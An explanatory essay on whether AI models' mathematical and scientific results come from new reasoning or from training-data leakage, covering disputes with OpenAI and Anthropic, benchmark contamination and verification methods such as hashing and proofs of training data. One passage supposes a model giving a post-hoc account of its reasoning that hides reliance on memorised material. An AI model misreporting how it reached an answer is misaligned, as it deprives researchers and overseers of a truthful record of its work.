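A group is a set of elements that can be combined and inverted, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. More exactly, for every finite set F of elements and every ε > 0, there must be a number n and a way of assigning to each element g a permutation φ(g) of n points, such that for all g and h in F

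d(φ(gh), φ(g)φ(h)) < ε, and d(φ(g), identity) > 1 − ε unless g is the identity

where d is the share of the n points that two permutations send to different places. The first condition makes the permutations combine almost as the group's elements do, and the second keeps distinct elements from collapsing into one. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group had this property.

Thom had worked on the question with Gabor Kun, and he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that soon after the announcement, Thom emailed Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke. He asked whether the conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. Sellke answered in one line that this had not happened.

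Thom thinks the reply dealt only with direct access. Read literally, it also denies any indirect effect, and he now calls it unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. His doubts grew in September, when OpenAI said it could not rule out an indirect effect of Buckmaster and Alpöge's data. If the company could not rule this out for them, it is hard to see how Sellke could rule it out for Thom in a single line, unless someone had checked Thom's records or his account was of a type that OpenAI does not train on. Sellke may have meant only direct access. We cannot tell from either reading whether the chats were in the training data.

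Going by the dates, Astra could have been trained on Thom's chats. He turned off training on his chats on 29 June, 33 days before the announcement, but the setting does not apply to what he wrote before then. The version of Astra that solved the problem must have existed by 1 August, so it cannot have been trained on the latest data OpenAI reports for the released model, which dates from 6 August. Chats from the winter and spring, however, would have been old enough to include.

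Thom is also suspicious because of the approach Astra used. Most researchers expected methods from the theory of quantum games to succeed, so he was surprised that Astra used the approach he had developed with Kun. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which relays a report in The Verge, he was also struck by the model's detailed command of methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising.

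But Thom and Kun had published their approach, and OpenAI acknowledged that the result drew largely on their earlier work. A model trained on their papers could have taken the approach and the technical detail from there. The resemblance to Thom's chats is also less surprising because people who invent a method are the most likely to be discussing how to extend it. Anyone who solved the problem by that method would probably have come close to their unpublished notes.

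Comparing the details of Astra's proof with Thom's chats would give better evidence than the choice of route. Thom could do this, since he has the chats and knows what he and Kun had published. A step that appears in the chats but in no paper would be real evidence of a leak if a competent reader of the papers would be unlikely to invent it. An arbitrary step, such as an odd choice of constant, would be the strongest evidence. If everything in the proof follows from the papers, the chats are not needed to explain it, though OpenAI may still have trained on them.

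By 10 September Thom had not claimed to have proof. He asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, arguing that only the company has the information needed to check. He also objected on ethical grounds to using researchers' unpublished work to improve models that are then used to compete with those researchers to publish first. OpenAI had not publicly answered him by that date.

### The Copenhagen team and the CRISPR-like enzyme

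In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

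Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Such guidance could reach the model without training, because a scientist who knows which kinds of gene to look for can put the hint in the prompt. The model's weights would not need to contain anything about the discovery. The records of the agents' instructions would show whether this happened.

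Independent discovery is also plausible. Two teams that search the same sequences in a DNA database for relatives of CRISPR may well find the same enzyme system. Such a coincidence is easier to believe than two long proofs independently sharing the same unusual steps. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does, so the overlap concerned only its existence.

Anthropic told The New York Times in September that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If the team could not see them, that rules out one way for the Copenhagen work to have influenced the people who set up the search. But the claim about training is hard to reconcile with the company's own summary for Claude Opus 5, which lists chats and coding sessions from users who gave permission. Anthropic may have meant only the model that did the search, or only transcripts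 from users who had not agreed to training. In the latter case, whether the Copenhagen team's transcripts could have been used for training depends on what account they used and whether they had left the training switch on.

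## How far does unknown training data weaken a claim of new reasoning?

An outsider cannot tell, in any of the disputes over unpublished work, whether the model had trained on the disputed idea. A sceptic who concludes that the model's success is therefore no evidence of reasoning at all is partly right. A success is evidence that a model can reason only to the extent that a model without that ability would have been likely to fail. A model that has trained on the solution may succeed without reasoning, so someone who doesn't know the training data cannot say how likely failure was without that ability.

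### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, makes the argument exact. Let A be the hypothesis that the model can work out problems of this difficulty. After a success,

odds of A = previous odds of A × P(success | A) / P(success | not A)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Let e be the chance that the solution was in the training data, and r the chance that the model would reproduce it if it was. The model then succeeds from memory with probability q = e × r. When memory fails, an able model solves the problem with probability a, and a model without the ability gets there by luck with probability g:

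P(success | A) = q + (1 − q)a

P(success | not A) = q + (1 − q)g

Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, and that a = 0.5, g = 0.001 and r = 0.6. These numbers are invented. The table shows the results for different values of e.

| Chance that the solution was in the training data | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 99% |
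| 1% | 72 | 95% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 68% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 35% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 25% |

Even a 1% chance that the proof was in the training data cuts the likelihood ratio for new reasoning by a factor of seven. Luck almost never produces a correct research proof, so memory becomes the main rival explanation as soon as it is possible.

The success is still useful evidence when e is unknown. Both probabilities are linear in e, so an investigator who thinks 1% and 50% equally likely can use the average, 25.5%. The chance that the model has the ability then rises from 20% to 48%. But two reasonable people may have very different averages, and they would need the training data to find out which is closer.

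The value of r matters just as much. If e is 50% but the model would reproduce the solution only 1% of the time, the chance of ability returns to 95%. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a single exposure barely changed the model's predictions, so a model is unlikely to reproduce a long proof it saw only once in training. But r could be high for a proof with many copies in the training data, or for a short answer practised in reinforcement learning.

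A model that can solve a problem by reasoning may still have recalled the answer this time. Suppose we already know that the model can solve such problems, and e is 10%. It then succeeds 53% of the time, and 6 of those percentage points come from memory, so any particular success has an 11% chance of being recall.

### Four degrees of prior exposure

The calculation treats exposure as all or nothing, but a model may have seen part of what it needed. In a familiar puzzle, someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. They can't, because every domino covers one black and one white square, and the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

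| What the model had seen | In the puzzle | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | The proof above | The model can recognise the problem and recall or reword the proof |
| The decisive idea | "Look at the colours" | It can turn an idea into a proof |
| The general method | Find a quantity that every move leaves unchanged | It can find the right idea within a known method |
| Background knowledge | Chessboards, dominoes, counting | It can find the method as well as the idea |

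In the puzzle, the idea is almost the whole proof, but in research, turning an idea into a proof can take years. A model that did so from someone else's hint would still have done difficult mathematics, though it would not have solved the problem on its own in the sense used in press releases.

The degrees also overlap. An idea from another field may need so much translation that it is closer to a general method. Distinguishing them still helps, because a model is much more likely to have seen some than others. A leading model has almost certainly trained on the background and on most published methods. Decisive ideas spread more widely than full solutions, since people mention them in talks and drafts long before they have a proof.

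### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Thomas Bloom's website catalogues the problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Epoch AI counts 1,217 of them, 652 still unsolved. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open and asked ChatGPT about it. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

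Sellke posted that the ten problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on Bloom's site means he personally does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

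The model gave Sawhney a reference, so Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, unfairly wrote that it had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. Weil's post left the references out. If the model had written out the proofs without naming a source, the mistake might have taken much longer to discover.

The episode is most useful for estimating e for obscure problems. By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Howlett counts at least two that a model solved with an original proof and little human help. So for some time, when an AI produced a solution to a minor problem on Bloom's list, it was more likely to be an overlooked solution than a new one. A solution to such a problem rarely merits a journal article and may not mention Erdős. Google's Gemini found that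 a passing remark in a 1981 paper had solved problem 1089, though the paper's author hadn't realised it.

Choosing problems carefully does not guarantee that their answers are absent from the training data. For a test called First Proof, eleven mathematicians chose ten problems that they had solved but not published, and tried them on language models first to check that no answer was in the training data. A partial proof of Martin Hairer's problem, which he had forgotten about, soon turned up in an archived copy of his website.

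### The citation dispute of August 2026

The ten results that OpenAI announced from Astra at the start of August were new. OpenAI originally said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (Willison, 2026). In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians objected that the proofs of two of them used recent published ideas without proper citation.

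One of them concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that suitable functions give upper limits on the density. Astra's proof applies the Mellin transform to these functions:

M(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(x) xˢ⁻¹ dx

Stretching or shrinking f only multiplies M(s) by a power of the scaling factor, which makes the transform convenient for questions of scale. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, objects that OpenAI presented this step as its first innovation, although it had already appeared in a 2016 paper he co-wrote. That 2016 paper was the first Google result for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform".

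Miller is sure that the model trained on his paper and asks what else could explain the similarity. The paper had been on arXiv for ten years, so he is very probably right about the training. But the Mellin transform is a standard tool, and a capable mathematician who had never read the paper might well have tried it. The paper has to be cited either way, because even a person who rediscovers a published idea has to cite it.

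It is less clear how much of the proof depends on the step. Scientific American writes that the proof hinges on it. Miller, who calls the overall result deeply impressive, compares OpenAI to an academic who plagiarises the "less-critical details" of a stunning discovery. If he is right that the step was less critical, the 2016 paper supplied a useful idea, but the decisive one came from elsewhere.

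The other result is the non-sofic group, where we can see fairly exactly what was old and what was new. HUN-REN (2026), the Hungarian research network that employs Gábor Kun, sets out the steps:

1. Kun had proved that the finite graphs approximating a certain kind of group can, after a negligible change, be split into well-connected pieces called expanders.
2. Kun and Andreas Thom had proved that a good enough approximation on a single expander forces any group that commutes with the first one to have strong finite approximations of its own.
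3. Astra found a way to match up Kun's separate pieces and extract one expander, so that the second theorem applies.
4. It then chose a copy of a known group, Thompson's group V, that cannot have the approximations the theorem demands. The contradiction shows that the combined group is not sofic.

The first two steps are published theorems, and the third and fourth are Astra's. The charge of missing citations is weak because OpenAI's manuscript names both theorems as its principal inputs. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier work, and he blamed the publicity. His complaint about the press release was justified, because the theorems date from 2016 and 2019, which contradicts the claim of a decade without progress.

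OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It planned small updates to the paper and changed the sentence about the missing decade of progress. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that people helped prepare the manuscripts but its system generated the mathematical arguments. None of this explains how the 2016 paper was overlooked. Miller had received no answer by 16 August.

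### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest objection to sceptics who suspect a model of copying a solution from its training data is that the solution may not have existed. This objection became stronger in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes 80 years of failed attempts by human mathematicians before that. Noga Alon, quoted in OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery*, thought it fair to say that everyone in the field had worked on the problem. Anyone who had solved it would have had every reason to publish.

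On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. If leaked solutions explained these results in general, many mathematicians would have had to solve well-known problems, tell nobody, and let their written solutions reach OpenAI.

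A few leaked solutions would explain only a small share of the results, but they would cast more doubt on each one. Suppose that solutions to 1 in 200 of the 4,000 problems had leaked, and that the model reproduced every one. That would account for 20 of the 372 results and leave 352 to explain. But any single result would then have about a 5% chance of being a leak (20/372), more than ten times the rate among the problems the company tried, because every leaked problem ends up among the successes. This calculation requires the number of attempts, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not given it for the ten August results.

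Some of the answers also contradicted what most experts believed. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a quantum computing problem that Aaronson helped to pose in 2007, and its answer was the opposite of what most people expected. A more famous case is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that it was 2. In November OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson admits in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had expected a proof of any value above 2 to be about as hard as the most famous open problem in computer science. A model that followed the prevailing opinion in its training data would have tried to prove the wrong answer.

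A claim that nobody had solved a problem means that nobody is known to have solved it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The same day, a reader of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) linked to an announcement of a proof by Alessandro Masullo. The reader suggested that a human might have proved it several months earlier, with a proof 2% as long. If so, the dates of that work matter as much as they would for a minor Erdős problem. The difference in length is evidence against copying, though, since a model that had learned a short proof would be unlikely to write one fifty times longer.

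Unknown training data no longer matters very much to the broad question of whether language models can produce new mathematics, because too many results would each need a separate secret source to explain them away.

### The narrower objection

Unknown training data could have contained the main ideas of a proof without containing the proof itself. An anonymous commenter in the Hacker News thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* thought it unlikely that anyone had solved the unit-distance problem and put the answer in the training data. But the commenter suggested that the main ideas might have been in the new material that AI companies pay many experts to write and outsiders never see. This is speculation, with no evidence about this particular proof, but ideas can enter training data this way.

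Unpublished work existed near some of the problems. One of the October results proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Aaronson mentions that many of his colleagues had been getting close to solving another of the October problems. In such cases a draft or a conversation could have contained something valuable, as in the disputes over Navier–Stokes and Thom's chats.

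The best evidence that the idea behind the Unique Games proof wasn't borrowed comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that Aaronson published, she said that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" unlike those researchers in the area normally use. She would probably have recognised an idea that was already circulating in the field. She also found the paper's citations "often irrelevant and confusing", so readers can't rely on them to learn where its ideas came from.

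This objection is mostly about credit. If Astra had learned the decisive idea of a proof from a private draft, it would still have had to prove the theorem, but the draft's author would have a strong claim to part of the discovery. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that anyone judging a human paper subtract whatever standard AI tools could reproduce and credit what remains, such as the choice of problem or a decisive observation. Similarly, earlier human work can be subtracted from an AI's proof. Subtracting everything in the papers of Kun and Thom from Astra's non-sofic proof leaves the matching of the pieces and the choice of V. Nobody outside the company can do the same for a private draft.

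### Recombining known ideas

Scientific American concluded that Astra's strength in the non-sofic proof was superhuman patience in assembling puzzle pieces, and that the proof involved no profound leap. We should judge whether that counts as new reasoning by a standard we are also willing to apply to people.

Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that mathematicians are often said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. His own is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He found this trick, and two papers that build on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative", but by the sceptic's standard both they and much of his own work would be recombination.

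The October result on the Riemann zeta function is a harder case. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, but they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined such a result without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Both comments can be fair, because the methods were familiar but nobody had seen that they could be combined.

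A reasonable test of new reasoning is whether people who knew the same earlier results, and wanted the new one, had failed to combine them. The non-sofic proof passes easily. Kun and Thom had proved the two theorems it combines and were still working on the question, and the second theorem had been public since 2019. Thom called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

A system that finds a new result by trying every pair of known theorems is still reasoning, because it has to work out whether each pair leads anywhere. A thousand theorems form 499,500 pairs, which is too many for a person to try but not for a machine. Choosing the right pair may not be enough either, since Kun's theorem didn't fit the Kun–Thom theorem until Astra had built the connection. But because a machine can search this way, one brilliant result is weaker evidence that it would have picked out the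 right idea at once.

### Records, altered problems and tracing

An account of how the model reached its answer should help. For the August results, OpenAI released the model's narration of its thinking on each problem. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues note that only these ten results come with the prompts, and they object to OpenAI calling compressed summaries "reasoning traces".

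A full record of the model's reasoning, with dead ends, failed lemmas and a gradual change of approach, would be decent evidence that it derived the result. A summary written afterwards is much weaker evidence, because a model that recalled an idea could describe a plausible way of discovering it. Even a full record can show that a model relied on memory more reliably than it can rule this out. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the Django task showed that it remembered a later version of the software, but the model could have used that memory without mentioning it.

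Changing the problem is a better check when possible. Suppose we remove one black and one white square from the chessboard instead of two corners of the same colour. The proof no longer applies, and dominoes can always cover the rest. A model that had memorised the proof would probably still answer that they can't, whereas one that understood it would not. The change has to alter the reasoning, not just the wording or the numbers, because models trained on rewritten murder mysteries also got better at other mysteries of the same type.

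The natural way to alter a research problem is to pose a closely related open question. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the result on the zeta function, and a model that can extend a method in several directions probably understands it well. Such extensions are evidence of what the model can do now, but they cannot show where the first idea came from.

The most direct approach is to trace an answer back to the training documents that influenced it. Ruis and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using influence functions on two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Roughly, the influence of a document on an answer is

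influence ≈ ∇ln p(answer) · H⁻¹ ∇ln p(document)

Here ∇ln p lists how a small change in each weight would affect the log-probability of the text, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sensitive the training loss is to each change. Suppose the model has only two weights and we ignore H. If the answer's list is (2, 1) and a document's list is (1, 3), the formula gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, which means training on that document made the answer more probable. A document with the list (−1, 2) gives 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, which means training on it had no effect on the answer's probability.

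The researchers compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. The answers to factual questions often appeared in the most influential training documents, while the answers to mathematical questions usually did not. Each factual question depended on largely different documents, but mathematical questions of the same type tended to depend on the same ones. These documents often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or in code. The models had apparently learned a general method and applied it to new numbers.

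This is good evidence that language models can produce an answer they have not seen, though it was more surprising in 2024 than it is now. But the questions were school exercises with countless worked examples on the web, which are a long way from a research proof. The researchers also searched only 2.5 billion tokens of pre-training data, so a document with the exact answer could have been outside the sample. They did not trace the reinforcement-learning data, which does far more to shape the models of 2026.

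Later work has made tracing faster or more direct, but not yet both. OLMoTrace is fast but matches only wording. Banaei and colleagues measured influence directly, but only the influence on how well the model predicted a text. Nobody has traced the key idea of a new proof to a training document, or shown that it had no such source.

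## What would let outsiders check the next claim?

Tracing the ideas in a finished model's output back to its training data is so hard that mathematicians and developers would do better to arrange for evidence to be kept before the model starts work.

### Sealed problems

Mathematicians can encrypt the answers to problems they have solved but not published, as they did for the ten problems in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each problem had a proof of about five pages or less. The mathematicians published the questions on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Anyone could enter using any model, and web search was allowed.

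The encryption kept the team's proofs from entrants for that week, but the team had already exposed some questions to Google and OpenAI by testing about 20 candidates on their models. The team turned off the setting that lets the companies train on chats, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The team interpreted OpenAI's terms as allowing the company to keep de-identified chats for longer.

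In the team's own tests, the models answered only the ninth and tenth questions correctly, and similar work had already been published for both. The ninth question extended a theorem that Joe Kileel, who wrote the question, had published in 2024. The model's argument differed from his, but Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof already existed. The model's answer to the tenth question was faster than the one written by the question's author, Tammy Kolda. She then searched for the main idea and found it in an earlier paper, which the model had not cited. Sealing an answer hides only the authors' own copy, and other people may have published most of it.

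OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James Lee says the model solved the ninth and tenth problems at the start and, in the company's estimation, at least three more as training went on. OpenAI also thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary. The authors' proofs were still sealed while the model improved, but the organisers had invited people to post their attempts online. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained later versions of the model on any of those attempts.

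The other dispute was about human help. The rules barred mathematical input from people, but nobody enforced them. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The company admitted the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in June 2026, in which the organisers ran every test themselves. They started each system on a fresh cloud machine, gave it the problems once, and allowed it 24 hours. They accepted only models that the public could use by 28 May. They asked the people who wrote the problems not to discuss them with an AI system unless its provider kept no data. Two or three experts graded each answer without knowing which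 system had written it, and the organisers published the systems' logs and code.

Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one of the four systems. The organisers had already dropped two candidate problems because a model found a published result that nearly answered them, but they missed a similar overlap in the second problem. Three systems solved it by adapting its author's published proof of a similar theorem, and several solutions used his terminology and even his labels without citing him. A grader who knew only that the author's proof of the second problem was unpublished might have mistaken these solutions for original arguments.

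Stricter rules also reduced the number of entrants. Scientific American reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups accepted the rules. By the third round, in October, Anthropic had also supplied a system. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and that ProofCouncil solved nine. ProofCouncil is an academic team's program that calls Astra and other models many times. The foundation behind the tests takes unrestricted donations from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it publishes the referees' reports, so readers can check the grading.

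These results are good evidence that a public model can do research-level mathematics. They can't confirm a claim about a famous open problem, because no one can seal the answer until someone has solved the problem.

The alternative is to test models on problems that nobody is known to have solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Because the researchers fixed the list and the budget beforehand, readers know how often the models failed. But the researchers concede that controlled conditions don't address contamination, since an "open" problem may have a forgotten solution.

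### FrontierMath and its held-out problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, the research group that built it, did not at first tell all the contributing mathematicians that OpenAI was paying for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI can see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3.

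The only reported barrier to training on the rest of the problems was a verbal agreement. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, reproduces a statement in which Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to use the problems in training. Outsiders have no way to check whether OpenAI kept the agreement. It matters more because most answers are a number or a formula, which models can easily learn through reinforcement learning.

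The held-out problems allow a comparison. On Tier 4, the hardest section, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, five of them from the held-out set:

| Problems | Number | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had the solutions | 28 | 3 | 11% |
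| Held out | 20 | 5 | 25% |

If GPT-5 Pro had memorised the solutions that OpenAI held, we would expect the opposite pattern. But there are too few problems to rule out a modest advantage, and the held-out problems may have been easier. The comparison could also miss some of the benefit of training on the test, because a model trained on 28 FrontierMath problems might also get better at the other 20, as happened with the murder mysteries.

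Withholding only the solutions also protects a test less than withholding the problems. OpenAI was to receive the problems for the set of 50, and could have paid mathematicians to solve them. Even when Epoch withholds the problems, it has to send them to OpenAI's computers to test a model there.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

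### Fixing a date without revealing the file

A mathematician who has a proof may want to establish when she had it without showing it to anyone. She can do this with a cryptographic hash, a function H that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. She publishes

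c = H(r ‖ draft)

where r is a long random number and ‖ means that she joins the two together. When she later releases r and the draft, anyone can compute the hash and confirm that it matches. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who knew that the file contained only a whole number could hash 1, 2, 3 and so on until one of them matched.

If someone publishes a file's hash somewhere with a reliable date, the hash shows that the file existed by that day. It doesn't show that the file was new that day, that the person who published the hash wrote the file, or that nobody else had seen it. Someone could also publish hashes of ten contradictory drafts and later reveal only the correct one, so a careful reader would want to know how many hashes that person had published.

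A developer can fix the date of a checkpoint in the same way, by hashing the file of weights. It can also hash a list of its training data. With four documents, it hashes each one to get h₁ to h₄, then combines the hashes in pairs:

root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that the third document was on the list, it reveals that document, h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂), from which anyone can recompute the root. With a billion documents, the proof needs only about 30 hashes. If the developer sorts the list by hash value and an auditor checks the sorting, the developer can also prove that a file is absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries its hash would fall between.

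This works only for exact files. Changing one word of a proof gives it an unrelated hash, so someone looking for the idea still needs to search the text, where paraphrases are hard to find.

### A protocol with dates

Suppose a company wants to show in 2027 that its model can solve a problem a mathematician has recently solved, and an independent organiser runs the test.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
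| 11 January | The company freezes a checkpoint. It publishes a hash of the weights and the root hash of its training data, including users' conversations, purchased problems and verifiers' files |
| 14 January | The mathematician finds the proof |
| 18 January | She publishes a hash of her draft |
| 1 February | The organiser checks the hash of the weights, gives the model the problem, and logs the prompt and every page or file the model opens |
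| 3 February | The organiser publishes a hash of the model's proof and the log |
| 10 February | The mathematician releases her draft, and the organiser releases the model's proof and the log |

If these dates are right, the checkpoint cannot have trained on her proof, because the weights were fixed three days before she found it. The log shows whether the model looked anything up or received a hint. The 3 February hash shows that nobody edited the model's proof after seeing hers.

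The 14 January date is the hardest to check. Her hash proves that the draft existed by the 18th, but a hash can't prove that it didn't exist in December. For that, outsiders have to rely on her notes, emails and collaborators' memories, which wouldn't reveal whether a stranger had solved the problem earlier and told nobody.

If she had found the proof on 10 December instead, the dates would not settle the matter, and an auditor would have to search the training data for her argument. The root hash would still help by showing that the company had not removed anything from the list after the dispute began.

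The organiser could avoid relying on anyone's memory by choosing the question at random after 11 January. For instance, the company could freeze its model, and the winning numbers of a public lottery could then select one of a million versions of a problem. Nobody could have known which version to put in the training data. Canary strings apply the same principle to documents. It works well for calculations, but it's hard to find a research problem with a million versions that can't all be solved by the same method.

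Hashes would have settled some of the Navier–Stokes dispute with little effort. Buckmaster and Alpöge checked their Euler proof in Lean on 22 August, and publishing a hash of it that day would have shown that they had it by then, without revealing any of it to OpenAI. OpenAI would have had to hash both versions of its model. None of these hashes would have shown whether the model had trained on the pair's older drafts.

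### Proving that the list of data is true

A root hash makes later changes to a list detectable, but the list could be false from the start. A company might leave out a set of problems it trained on, and every later check against the root would still succeed.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes procedures, called proofs of training data, that would let a developer convince a verifier of what a model had trained on. The developer gives the verifier the training data in the order it was used, the training settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for those intervals, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, so that it can't choose convenient ones afterwards.

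The verifier can save computation by checking whether each checkpoint predicts the most recent training documents unusually well, an effect that fades as training continues. If the developer lists a batch of documents that it never used, the next checkpoint won't show this effect for them. In the researchers' tests, their checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

Such checks are much better at finding a large falsification than a small one. Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If the company falsified 100 stretches, the chance of catching at least one is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it hid a single proof in one stretch, the chance of catching it is 2%. Repeated training also rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computer chips can add numbers in a different order each time. The verifier therefore has to accept small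 differences, so small changes to the data could go undetected.

The verifier in this scheme sees the data and the weights, which companies guard closely. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing any of the private inputs. But producing one takes far more computation than the training itself, which makes it infeasible for the largest models.

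### Models that stop at a known year

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen year and ask it about later discoveries. If a model trained on nothing after 1900 worked out special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, it could not have copied his paper. The graders would know the right answer, and they wouldn't need to keep anything secret.

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each model using only text available by its cutoff date. They tested the models on standard language tasks and on predicting the next day's stock returns from financial news. On the stock predictions, the models did about as well as a much larger Llama model trained on later text. They concluded that knowledge of the future had given ordinary models only a modest advantage in that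 task. The Ranke-4B models, from a group led from the University of Zurich, have earlier cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946, and are meant mainly for historical research.

Neither project is a test of scientific discovery. The models are small by current standards, and a model with a 1900 cutoff can train only on surviving text that has been scanned. If it fails to discover relativity, it may be too small or have too little data. A success would be far more informative, but only if the training data contained nothing written after the cutoff.

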